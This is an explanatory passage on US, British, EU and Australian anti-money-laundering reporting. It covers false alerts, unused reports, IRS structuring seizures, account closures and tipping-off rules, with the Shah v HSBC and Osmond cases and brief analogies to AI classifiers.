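The mildest kind of false positive is an alert that the bank closes without filing a report. An often-quoted estimate is that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. It deserves little weight unless whoever quotes it can name the banks, the year and the definition of *false* behind it, because a bank can quickly change its rate by changing its software's settings. In the example above, almost 96% of flags were wrong even though the software was good, so a rate of 90 to 95% would not be surprising and would not prove that a bank's software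 was bad. Closing an alert also does not prove that the customer was innocent, since the employee may have found too little to report.

Another kind is a report that nobody uses, and businesses file millions of reports a year. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts more than 4.1 million SARs in calendar year 2025, about 8% more than in 2024. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of them, and casinos, money transmitters and other businesses filed the rest. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of FinCEN's annual review, gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The difference in dates cannot explain the gap, because Forvis Mazars' figures put both 2024 and 2025 below 4.2 million. The two sources must count filings differently, so comparisons between years should use only one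 of them.

CTRs are far more numerous. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million in fiscal 2024, or about 56,000 a day, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the system, cites a FinCEN total of 28.7 million reports of all kinds for fiscal 2025.

Investigators open few of the CTRs. GAO found that, by the end of fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access 5.4% of the about 167 million CTRs filed since the start of fiscal 2014. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' CTRs during 2023. Even among the CTRs filed in 2014, which had had the most time to become useful, agencies had opened only 7.6% through the portal by the end of fiscal 2023.

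These percentages can overstate or understate how many reports investigators read. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once, and each counts as accessed even if no one reads it. An investigator can also read a report's main details on the search results page, which leaves no record. Officials from two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that their investigators would normally open a relevant report, so the unrecorded use is probably too small to change the overall conclusion.

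A bank that files a SAR tells the government that it suspects a named person, so an unused SAR is closer to a false accusation than an unused CTR, which expresses no suspicion. Financial institutions reported structuring in SARs more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and for most of that period agencies opened such reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. Dividing the second number by the first would not give the share of reports that investigators used, because they may open one report many times and never open another.

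The two remaining kinds directly harm the customer. One is a sanction on lawful money, for which an official audit provides unusually good figures. The other is the closure of an innocent customer's account, which can follow when a bank files repeatedly on the same person. Filing totals and access records don't count closures, so they can't be used to calculate how often this happens. A good estimate would require the bank's true reason for each closure and independent evidence of whether the customer had done anything wrong. The reason is hard to obtain because SARs are confidential. The base-rate calculation suggests that banks could close many innocent people's accounts if they acted on suspicion alone.

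### The case for keeping reports that nobody reads

Law enforcement agencies argue that a report nobody has opened can still be useful, because they search the reports once they have a suspect, and nobody can know in advance which customer will become one. In GAO's survey of the agencies with direct access, an estimated 96% had used currency transaction reports (CTRs) between 2021 and early 2024, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. A CTR can name the employee who carried a business's cash to the bank, which the bank's own records may not. A search that finds no CTRs can also be useful, because it may reveal that a bank has not been filing them.

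Tax investigators make the strongest claims. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports that almost 89% of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, in fiscal 2025 had a filing connected to the main suspect. Only 11.7% began with one. The IRS (2026) also counted more than 3.9 million searches of the filings that year.

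The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with tens of millions of reports filed a year, many people who run cash businesses will be named in one, whether or not it helps an investigator. The agencies' answers about substitutes are more informative. An estimated 90% told GAO that they could have used SARs instead of CTRs, and 64% that they could have done so with similar efficiency.

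Officials from many agencies also told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid CTRs, and that the changed behaviour is easier to notice. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the reports. Without the reporting rule, the evading shopkeeper would have made a single deposit and looked like any other customer who'd had a good week.

These are reasonable grounds for collecting and keeping reports, as long as a stored report has little effect on the customer. But the government did not always just store the reports.

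### Seizures of lawful money

Investigators from the IRS and other agencies used to search the bank reports for patterns that looked like structuring and then seize the money. They relied on civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep property connected to an offence without convicting its owner. A seizure required a judge to agree that there was probable cause. If the owner contested the case, the government could keep the money only by showing that a violation was more likely than not.

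In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed a random sample of these seizures. The sample came from 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had made civil seizures, mainly for structuring, between fiscal 2012 and 2014. TIGTA drew 306 investigations and dropped five that didn't belong, leaving 301. The files contained enough information to judge the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those (91%), TIGTA found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity other than the alleged structuring.

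The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners in the lawful-source cases were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

Several larger sums appear in the same audit, and they are easy to confuse with the $17.1 million.

| Seizures mainly for structuring | Investigations | Seized | Forfeited |
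|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and criminal, fiscal 2012–2015 | 736 | $193.1 million | not stated |
| Civil only, fiscal 2012–2015 | 649 | $130.6 million | $57.5 million |
| Audited sample, fiscal 2012–2014 | 301 | $54.2 million | $28.3 million |
| Lawful source and no tax violation found, within the sample | 231 | not stated | $17.1 million |

The investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA obtained usable documents for 235 of the investigations, and in 209 of these the documents listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed some above $10,000, the kind of inconsistency that led judges to overturn Dewey Taylor's structuring convictions. In 87, the bank had added up the day's transactions and filed a CTR anyway. Investigators interviewed the owner before the seizure in only six of the 235.

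Agents usually interviewed the owner later the same day, before the owner knew the money was gone. In five of the 229 interviews TIGTA could read, agents advised the owner of rights such as the right to remain silent. In 54 cases the owner offered a reasonable explanation, such as withdrawing cash to buy stock or, like the grocer, keeping within the limits of an insurance policy. The auditors found that agents had considered or checked the explanation in 11 of those cases.

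The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of these owners were innocent of structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner both knew that larger cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping theirs below $10,000 on purpose. Many of those owners had probably committed the offence as Congress rewrote it in 1994, though some may have known as little about the form as Nader Baydoun did. In 39 interviews, owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, including one who had wanted to "stay off the IRS's radar".

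The same interviews give a better estimate of how often owners were wrongly accused. In 59 of them, about a quarter, the owner said they did not know that any form was required. If those owners were telling the truth, they were not structuring. The 91% measures how often the programme missed its intended target. The IRS's internal manual describes seizure as a tool to disrupt and dismantle criminal enterprises, but these owners were mostly running ordinary businesses.

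The IRS correctly objected that the law does not require structured money to come from a crime, and it argued that the auditors were wrong to distinguish between legal and illegal sources. TIGTA replied that the agency had abandoned the purpose it had set for itself, but did not claim that the seizures were illegal.

Easy cases were attractive because they were quick. Some federal prosecutors' offices promoted what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which investigators identified a pattern, took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on. A drug trafficker's finances might take years to untangle, but investigators could get a list of $9,500 deposits directly from bank reports. Agencies that helped with a case could also ask for a share of the proceeds. State and local agencies received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited, though the auditors did not call the money a motive.

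Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took the case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had filed too late. The others faced legal costs and, in some cases, possible prosecution. In at least 37 cases, the government appeared to have bargained over not prosecuting as part of the settlement. Outcomes often had little to do with what the owner had done. A car dealership that denied structuring, and said it routinely made deposits below $10,000, lost all of the roughly $262,000 seized. A gun dealer whose case was handled by the same field office had apparently structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit, but he got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized.

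The IRS changed its policy in October 2014, days before the *New York Times* published an article about the seizures. The agency would no longer seize money for structuring alone if the source was lawful, unless circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The Justice Department announced a similar restriction in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting former owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime.

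Under the reforms, banks still report suspicious patterns and investigators can still follow them up, but the IRS now needs evidence of something more than structuring before it seizes the money. That seems the right fix, because a pattern of deposits is a poor reason to empty an account, even if it is a sensible reason to ask questions. An AI company would repeat the IRS's mistake if it suspended users because a classifier had flagged a series of reworded prompts.

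### The 2026 proposals

The proposal that would do most to reduce over-reporting would limit when banks are punished. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The consultancy BDO explains that the rules would reserve enforcement and significant supervisory action for "significant or systemic" failures, rather than isolated technical defects. This resembles Takáts's advice, since a bank with a sound programme would have less to fear from one missed report and less reason to file on everyone. Public comments closed on June 9, 2026, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

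Proposals to change the thresholds include both increases and reductions. The CTR threshold remains $10,000 while Congress and the Treasury consider raising it. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, September 2026) describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that on November 9 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to make financial institutions keep records of some cross-border transfers from $250, leaving the existing $3,000 threshold in place.

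Ten days later FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks and brokers to check who owns a business each time an existing customer opens another account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, cites FinCEN's estimate of 5.46 million such account openings a year by businesses and other legal entities. The change would reduce paperwork but not alter what counts as suspicious.

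Raising the CTR threshold would greatly reduce the number of reports, because so many cash transactions are only slightly above it. Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of CTRs in fiscal 2023 by 65%, and recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of CTRs that nobody uses, by raising the threshold or exempting more customers. FinCEN agreed with the recommendation, but criminal investigators at the IRS disagreed, and an estimated 76% of the agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would make fighting crime harder.

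The investigators have a good argument against a $20,000 threshold, which would have removed more than half of the CTRs used in IRS investigations. The median amounts on those reports were between $12,000 and $12,543. The higher threshold would also have removed many reports that never helped anyone, and some of the lost information would still have been available in SARs. Raising the threshold would do less for people wrongly suspected of structuring. Customers who now deposit $9,000 for innocent reasons would be well below the new threshold, but a business that takes in $19,000 a day would be just below it and could then be suspected.

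## What banks tell customers about rules and decisions

About a quarter of the business owners whom agents interviewed in the IRS seizure cases said they had not known that large cash transactions required a form. *Rule disclosure*, which means telling everyone what the rules are, can reduce this ignorance. The law places much tighter limits on *case disclosure*, which means telling one person that they are under suspicion. Closing an account falls between the two, because the bank has to tell the customer about the decision, but the reason may be a suspicion that it must keep secret.

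### The public notice

FinCEN's leaflet *Notice to Customers* explains why a bank asks for a customer's driver's license and Social Security number. It says that banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) whatever the customer's reasons for using cash, and that no general rule forbids large amounts of cash. It also warns that breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime, with penalties that include prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

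Structuring is a crime even when the money is lawful, and only one of FinCEN's four examples involves illegal earnings. John sells his truck for $15,000 in cash, deposits half in the morning and takes the other half to a different employee later that day. Jane needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business and cashes a $9,000 check on each of two days. A married couple spread the proceeds of a vehicle sale across different accounts. Bob wires his illegal earnings in $6,000 installments. The selection is sensible because people with lawful money are the most likely to assume that the rule does not apply to them.

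But every customer in the leaflet is guilty, and FinCEN has to state the guilty purpose each time. Without that, Jane might be paying two suppliers on two days. The leaflet leaves out innocent customers, such as the grocer who keeps her deposits small because of her insurance policy. A cautious reader in her position could conclude that she is breaking the law. Adding her case would give evaders an excuse to copy, but a bank can check it by asking to see the policy.

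FinCEN suggests that banks give the leaflet to new customers who expect to deal in a lot of cash and to anyone who asks about a particular transaction. Banks don't have to use it, so a customer may first hear about the report during a cash transaction.

### At the teller's window

Suppose a café owner brings in $12,000 in cash after a street festival, and the teller starts filling out a currency transaction report (CTR). The owner can let the teller finish and ask what the form is for. A CTR is not secret from the person it names, according to BankersOnline's *Allowed CTR Info for Employee to Give Customer* (2018), an advice column for bank staff.

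If the owner instead asks to deposit only $9,500, the bank has reason to look more closely. When Treasury first defined structuring by regulation in 1989, its examples of behavior characteristic of structuring included a customer who hears about the report and then tries to take back enough cash to bring the transaction down to $10,000 or less. The Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines “Structuring”* (1989), a bulletin for savings institutions, reprints the rule.

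An owner who keeps $500 of $12,000 for the till still deposits $11,500, which the bank will report, so the owner can't be keeping the cash to avoid the report. An owner who keeps $2,500 may also need change for the till, but the teller would have to ask, because the remaining $9,500 is below the reporting threshold.

A customer who leaves with all the cash can look suspicious too. FFIEC's *Appendix F*, a list of warning signs for banks and examiners, includes customers who are reluctant to go ahead with a transaction after hearing that the bank must report it, and customers who try to talk an employee out of filing the report. It also includes businesses that ask for an exemption from the reports, although the rules let banks exempt some customers. The FFIEC cautions that a warning sign is not by itself evidence of a crime. Still, once the teller has mentioned the report, going ahead with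 the transaction is the only response unlikely to raise questions.

A bank can learn more from these reactions than from its deposit records. Someone who deposits $9,900 twice in a week may never have heard of the report, but when a customer reduces a deposit seconds after hearing about it, the report may have affected the choice.

A teller who helps a customer structure transactions also commits a crime. Treasury's 1989 rule allows staff to explain the law but not to advise on evading it. In the rule's example, an employee tells a customer that the bank must report same-day cash above $10,000, that it does not have to report smaller amounts, and that structuring to evade the report is illegal. The employee has done nothing wrong, even if the customer then deposits $9,000. The bank files no CTR on that deposit, but it should report the customer if the circumstances suggest structuring.

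A bank employee may not advise a customer to deposit part of the cash today and the rest tomorrow to avoid a report. In *Avoiding Filing CTR*, Golliher and Insley answered a banker who had overheard a colleague do this, and both treated it as a likely crime. The customer might have worked out the same plan from the lawful explanation, but the colleague proposed the evasion and helped carry it out.

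Some banks give tellers a script to deal with this risk. BankersOnline's *How Much Can Customer Withdraw w/o CTR Filed?* (2012) recommends the FinCEN leaflet or, failing that, one sentence saying that the bank must complete a CTR for cash transactions above $10,000. If the customer asks whether exactly $10,000 would avoid the report, the teller repeats the sentence word for word. This protects the teller, but the sentence leaves out what an honest customer most needs to know, that splitting the cash to avoid the report is a crime. Shakeel Ahmad's bank manager left out the same fact in 1989.

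Sometimes the business itself splits a transaction. The IRS's *4.26.13 Structuring* (2025), a manual for staff who examine check cashers, money transmitters and similar firms, describes firms that cash a large check, pay out less than $10,000 and tell the customer to come back the next day for the rest. Others split a transaction without the customer's knowledge. When examiners interview a firm's customers, they may ask only enough to learn whether the firm knew about the structuring or helped with it.

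The manual also advises examiners to ask why a transaction was done the way it was before asking what the person knows about reporting. Starting with the law can make people defensive and less willing to explain. In one example, a customer wants to wire $12,000. The firm usually charges $100 per transfer but has a special rate of $20 for transfers below $4,500, so the customer sends three transfers of $4,000 and saves $40. An examiner who started with the reporting rule might never hear about the special rate. When the examiner does turn to the law, the manual recommends open questions, such as when the person learned of the reports and who told them.

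### Does a public threshold help evaders?

A public threshold helps some customers avoid reports. In BankersOnline's *Structuring question teller response*, a banker describes a customer who asked how much he could deposit without a report, then made two deposits of just under $10,000 over the next two days.

But this customer drew attention to himself by asking. Someone who looks up the threshold at home and splits his cash carefully may never appear in a banker's anecdote or a court report, so we can't tell from cases like this customer's how many evaders the public figure helps. Comparing a published threshold with a secret one would be a better test, but it would be hard to arrange because the $10,000 figure has been public for decades and anyone can learn it by making one large deposit.

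Knowing the threshold also protects an evader less than it might seem. In Treasury's *Administrative Ruling 88–1* (1988), a man buys between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's checks every day, goes to different tellers, and has the checks made out to names like "John Smith". He never passes $10,000 in a day, so the bank files no currency transaction report (CTR), but Treasury told the bank to telephone the IRS immediately. Staying below the threshold also means extra fees and time, and may require other people and other institutions, according to the IRS manual.

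Telling people the rule has a clearer benefit for honest customers, who learn what to do, and it makes later evasion easier to prove, because customers can no longer claim they didn't know. Treasury relied on both effects in a companion ruling about a woman who deposits $15,000 and mentions that a relative in France mailed it to her. The law requires her to file her own report on cash arriving from abroad. Treasury "strongly encouraged" the bank to tell her about this duty, and to contact the customs service if she knew about it and still disregarded it.

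The evidence therefore favors publishing the reporting rule, though it doesn't show how large either effect is. That evidence doesn't support publishing the settings of a bank's monitoring software. To comply, the café owner needs to know about the $10,000 threshold and the ban on splitting, but doesn't need to know that a filter adds up fifteen days of deposits, which would be very useful to an evader. An AI company can make the same distinction between its usage policy and the sensitivity of its classifiers.

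### When a bank freezes or closes an account

A customer under suspicion learns much less. An American bank that closes an account after filing a SAR must still keep the report secret. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* refers examiners to guidance from January 2021 and October 2025 on whether to keep a suspected customer.

Britain has published more about what happens to these customers. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, collected data from 34 banks, building societies and payment firms, amid concern that some were closing accounts because of customers' political views. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) reports no confirmed case of a firm doing so. Firms had recorded political or other opinions as the reason for four actions against accounts, but the main reason was the customer's behavior, such as racist language to staff.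 The FCA warned that it could have missed other cases because of poor records.

The rates of suspension and closure varied enormously between firms. These ranges cover the middle half of firms of each type:

| Personal accounts, July 2022 to June 2023 | Banks and building societies | Payment firms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 0.03% to 1.5% | 3.1% to 25.5% |
| Closed | 0.1% to 2.6% | 2.4% to 44.9% |

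The figures are rough, because some firms counted customers and others counted accounts. They also include many harmless closures. The reasons firms gave most often were dormancy and concerns about financial crime. Dormancy can be harmless, because many people use a payment firm only occasionally, for example to send money abroad. The financial crime category includes both people whom a firm suspected and people who couldn't produce the right documents.

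The FCA traced many of the freezes to the order in which firms did their checks. Some payment firms let customers open an account quickly and pay money in, then asked for more documents when the balance grew or the customer tried to take money out. The account stayed frozen while the customer found the documents and an overstretched team read them. Some newer banks that relied on quick online sign-up restricted accounts before fully investigating the activity that worried them. The FCA concluded that weak controls were causing too much freezing, and the payment firms it had spoken to accepted that they needed to improve.

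The payment firms said they could not tell customers why their accounts were frozen, because they might commit a crime by tipping off a suspect. That constraint is real, but it explains only part of the silence, since a firm that hasn't recorded its reason can't explain it even when the law allows. The FCA's follow-up, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), found that some firms had kept very brief or unclear records of their decisions, or none. Several changed their stated reasons for some cases after staff reread the files, and many had put large numbers of cases under "other". Some cited "reputational risk" when the real worry was something else, such as the safety of staff.

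### What an innocent customer can do

A British customer can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. According to the FCA, the Ombudsman has a dedicated team for account closures, which can assess sensitive matters such as concerns about financial crime. The Ombudsman can order the firm to pay compensation or reopen the account, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Customers can also ask the firm for a copy of the personal data it holds on them.

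The nine largest banks and building societies must offer a free basic account to eligible people who can't get another account. They may refuse only on a few grounds, which don't include reputational risk. But the FCA saw no evidence that these banks mentioned basic accounts to customers whose accounts they were closing for reputational reasons.

The Ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in the financial year 2023/24, 44% more than the year before, according to City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. In the breakdown in Kubiak (2024), *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*, 705 complaints were in a restricted category that includes concerns about financial crime and money laundering.

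The Ombudsman upheld 36% of closure complaints that year, up from 27% or less in earlier years. That is close to the 37% that Credit Connect's *Motor finance commissions lead to record complaint figures* gives for complaints of every kind. The rate doesn't show how many closures were mistakes, because most people who lose an account may never complain to the Ombudsman, and those who do probably have stronger cases. The Ombudsman can also compensate a customer for too little notice when the closure itself was justified. But firms had made some mistake in over a third of the closure cases, which is too many to dismiss complaints as coming from customers whom the bank was right to remove.

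### The British rules of 2026

New British rules require a firm that ends an open-ended contract for payment services to give at least 90 days' notice instead of two months, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinizes the government's assessments of new regulations. The firm must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and mention any right to complain to the Ombudsman. The rules came into force on April 28, 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts* (2026) had confirmed shortly beforehand. They apply only to contracts made on or after that date, so they don't cover someone who opened an account in 2020.

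The exceptions matter more for people under suspicion. *UK strengthen protections against debanking*, a guide from the law firm TLT, lists exceptions for customers who have failed identity and background checks and for cases where the payment firm has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime. Firms can also agree with corporate customers that the new requirements won't apply. An earlier draft required a "reasonable belief" that there was serious crime, according to FIN.'s *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*, but the final version requires only grounds for suspicion. In the House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), one peer called the exceptions wide-ranging and noted that they cover public order and harassment offences. Even where no exception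 applies, a firm must withhold any reason it would be unlawful to give.

The rules will therefore give the most help to customers whom a bank drops for commercial reasons. In the FCA's data, suspicion of financial crime was among the most common reasons for the closures, suspensions and refusals that customers complained to firms about. An innocent customer under suspicion may still get neither the 90 days' notice nor an explanation. The Ombudsman can help such customers more than the right to reasons can, because its staff can examine the bank's suspicion and order the bank to reopen the account without telling the customer what the suspicion was.

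## Tipping-off rules: what must stay secret and why

*Tipping off* means telling someone that they are the subject of a report or investigation. Suppose a bank reports the grocer who keeps her deposits small because of her insurance policy. A year later, after the authorities have lost interest, she asks whether the bank reported her. An American bank is still not allowed to tell her. A British bank may tell her if doing so is no longer likely to harm an investigation, but it doesn't have to.

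### Two kinds of ban

American law forbids anyone at a bank to tell "any person involved in the transaction" that the bank has reported it, according to the text of 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2) in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). The ban applies even if the disclosure would do no harm, and it has no end date.

Under section 333A of Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, disclosing a report or a money laundering investigation is an offence only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A person who neither knows nor suspects that the disclosure is likely to do so commits no offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

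Like the American ban, the main prohibition in Article 73 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), most of which applies from July 2027, contains no test of harm. Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) reproduces the article. Recommendation 21 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards for national laws on money laundering, has no such test either. Financial Crime Academy's *Confidentiality Of SARs And Tipping Off* quotes its wording.

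Australia narrowed its tipping-off offence on March 31, 2025. Before then, businesses could not disclose a report, or anything from which someone could reasonably infer one, according to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. They now commit an offence only if the disclosure would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice an investigation.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they may not disclose | Must harm be likely? | Main exceptions |
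|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Financial institutions, their present and former staff, agents and contractors; government officials | That someone has reported the transaction | No | Officials may disclose as their duties require |
| Britain | Anyone who learns of the matter through a regulated business, such as a bank or a solicitor handling a house purchase | A report, or an actual or contemplated investigation | Yes | Some sharing within groups and between institutions; disclosure to supervisors or to detect crime |
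| European Union | Regulated businesses, their staff, agents and distributors | That the business is assessing a transaction for suspicion, or has reported it | No | Disclosure to supervisors and investigators; some sharing within groups |
| Australia | Regulated businesses and individuals, such as banks and casinos | Information about a report | Yes, or reasonably possible | Disclosure to AUSTRAC |
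| FATF standard | Financial institutions, their directors and staff | That they are filing a report or related information | No | Lawyers and accountants may try to talk a client out of a crime |

Australia's reform did more to help banks talk to each other than to help them talk to customers. MinterEllison's *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act* points out that the old ban could stop unrelated companies from warning each other about fraud and scams. A bank that wants to explain itself to a customer still has to guess at the consequences. According to Bright Law's *Austrac guidance for the changes to tipping off*, AUSTRAC expects a business to consider the harm to a possible future investigation, even if it knows of none today.

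The rules also take effect at different stages. The British offence covers an employee's report to the bank's own *nominated officer*, who decides whether to inform the authorities, so secrecy can begin before anyone outside the bank knows. The European ban begins earlier, while the bank is still assessing the transaction.

### Shah v HSBC

In July 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman living in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million from a Swiss account to HSBC Private Bank in London. He told his account manager that someone was trying to get into the Swiss account and that he would soon want to send the money back. On September 20 he asked HSBC to return it. The bank replied the next day that it could not because it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

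HSBC suspected the money came from crime and had reported this to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), which received such reports at the time. Under British law, the bank then needed consent to make the payment. If SOCA did not refuse within seven working days, the bank could go ahead, but a refusal could hold the money for another 31 days. SOCA consented on October 2, and HSBC sent the money the next day.

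A much smaller payment had already caused more trouble. On September 26 Shah had asked HSBC to send $7,282.50 to Kabra, a former employee in Zimbabwe. HSBC held this payment too, because its nominated officer considered the whole account tainted. Shah told Kabra that the bank had frozen his accounts, and Kabra told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. The police searched Shah's home and office on October 5.

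Zimbabwe's central bank then asked Shah to explain the British investigation. On November 2 he asked a senior HSBC manager for a letter stating which authority had received the report and when, and confirming that it had cleared him. According to Shah, the manager told him he had been investigated and cleared, but refused to put anything in writing. After Shah complained about the manager, HSBC gave notice that it would close his account. It also delayed two more large payments in February 2007, only because it had already reported the first two.

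In April 2007 the central bank seized Shah's investments in Zimbabwe, which it valued at $307 million. The bank decided to release them in June, without interest, after SOCA wrote that it had never been conducting a criminal investigation into him. Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million, mostly in lost interest.

HSBC at first won without a trial. The Court of Appeal reversed part of that ruling in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), because otherwise any bank could refuse a customer's instructions, say it had been suspicious, and never have to prove it. HSBC would have to show that it had actually suspected money laundering. The judges also thought it arguable that Shah must at some point become entitled to know more.

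But HSBC still had an easy test to pass. To suspect something, a person must think there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not rest on reasonable grounds. So a customer who proves the suspicion was careless, or even irrational, still loses if the bank honestly held it.

HSBC's nominated officer, Michael Wigley, gave evidence over six days. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and passed on about 4,500. He said that moving $28 million in and out within a few months had looked to him like *layering* (moving money around to hide where it came from). He also said he had found Shah's explanation implausible, but the account manager had already checked it with the Swiss bank. Wigley accepted that if he had spoken to her, he would have learned it was true and lost that reason for suspicion. He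 had other reasons, including the size of the transfer, Shah's connection with Zimbabwe and not knowing where the money had been before Switzerland.

The High Court dismissed the claim in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). Both sides now agreed that the money was not criminal, but the judge found that Wigley had honestly suspected it was, which was enough to excuse the delays. He also found that the central bank had acted mainly on its own concerns, which predated the delayed payments, and that HSBC could not have foreseen the losses. HSBC had no duty to give Shah the information he wanted and had to withhold it until July 2007.

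The case therefore shows how a customer can bear the consequences of a bank's mistake, though it is poor evidence that secrecy can cost him $300 million. Wigley misjudged the explanation. A call to a colleague could have corrected him, but he didn't make it, and the bank owed Shah nothing for that. Shah also had the facts to correct him, but nobody would tell him about the misjudgment. He had to wait for his money and answer to the authorities in Zimbabwe without being able to say what HSBC had suspected.

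The trial judge answered part of this complaint by quoting an earlier Court of Appeal decision, which said that Parliament had accepted a "limited interference" with customers' payments in order to fight money laundering, and that most delays lasted no more than seven working days. That is a fair defence of holding a payment, but a much weaker one of staying silent for months after the payment has gone through.

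### What a guilty customer could do with a warning

The usual argument for secrecy is that a warned suspect can move money, destroy records or agree on a story with other people. William Osmond, an English solicitor, gave a client the chance to do all of these. In June 2018 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which suspected money laundering, telephoned him about £4 million that the client had lent towards an £8 million house in London. Osmond rang the client the next day and soon flew to Malta to see him. They worked out how to answer the SFO's questions, and Osmond forged a letter to give to the investigators.

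A jury convicted William Osmond of tipping-off and forgery, and he received a nine-month suspended prison sentence. His attempt to appeal was the first publicised challenge to a tipping-off conviction, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses first tipping off challenge* (2026). His lawyer argued that the prosecution had not shown that the warning changed what information the SFO received. In *R v William Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal replied that the prosecution didn't have to show this. The offence depends on whether harm was likely at the time, and the judges thought that telling the target of an investigation was "inherently likely" to cause it.

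This inference is plausible for guilty people, but the grocer has no criminal money to move. If the bank told her about its suspicion, she would probably send it her insurance policy. However, the bank cannot know that she is innocent, and even if she is, a warning to her might reach someone who isn't. For example, a man who has sold his van for cash might ring the buyer to ask why the bank is worried, and the buyer might be a drug dealer. The judge in Shah's case made a similar point, accepting police evidence that the investigation extended to other people and to the source of the money.

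The value of secrecy also depends on what the customer can already see. The detective who dealt with HSBC's first report testified that, when considering consent, he was mindful that holding up the transfer would itself alert people. By the end of October 2006, Shah had worked out that HSBC might be acting under the money laundering law, and a few days later he had read that law. The judge answered that Shah had only an "inkling" and did not know why the bank had reported him. That distinction matters for protecting the details of an investigation but less for protecting the money, because a launderer with an inkling would already have a good reason to move whatever he could.

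### Detectors, reprisals and other people's cases

A second argument for secrecy is that customers who learn what made the bank suspicious can avoid doing it again. Even a yes or no could help them, because if banks confirmed reports on request, a launderer could open four accounts, try a different method in each, and ask which ones the bank had reported. This is probing, like the poisoner's changes of profession, and a strong reason not to answer such questions quickly or automatically.

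An innocent customer such as the grocer wants the same information, because she can explain her deposits only if she knows they are the problem. A bank can reveal less by asking her about them without saying which filter they triggered, but a launderer asked the same question would still learn what the bank has noticed.

Reprisals are another danger. The Court of Appeal has observed that money launderers "are no respecters of persons who report them". An angry but honest customer is much less dangerous, but might still make life unpleasant for a teller in a small town. The risk of reprisals is a stronger reason to hide who made a report than to hide that the report exists. HSBC was able to give Shah copies of internal messages with the staff's names removed, according to Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011), though removing names would offer less protection in a branch with only two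 tellers.

The argument for secrecy that is hardest on innocent customers comes from a letter SOCA sent to Shah's solicitors in June 2007. SOCA argued that if it routinely told people they were not under investigation, refusing to comment would reveal who was. It therefore had to refuse to answer innocent people too, to protect its investigations of others.

SOCA made an exception for Shah in that same letter by saying that it was not investigating him. But even an agency that wants to give a customer a true and useful answer can find it difficult, and the judge later called the statement misleading. The Metropolitan Police, a separate force, had opened an investigation soon after HSBC's report, and a detective had concluded in a closing report in March 2007 that there were insufficient grounds to continue.

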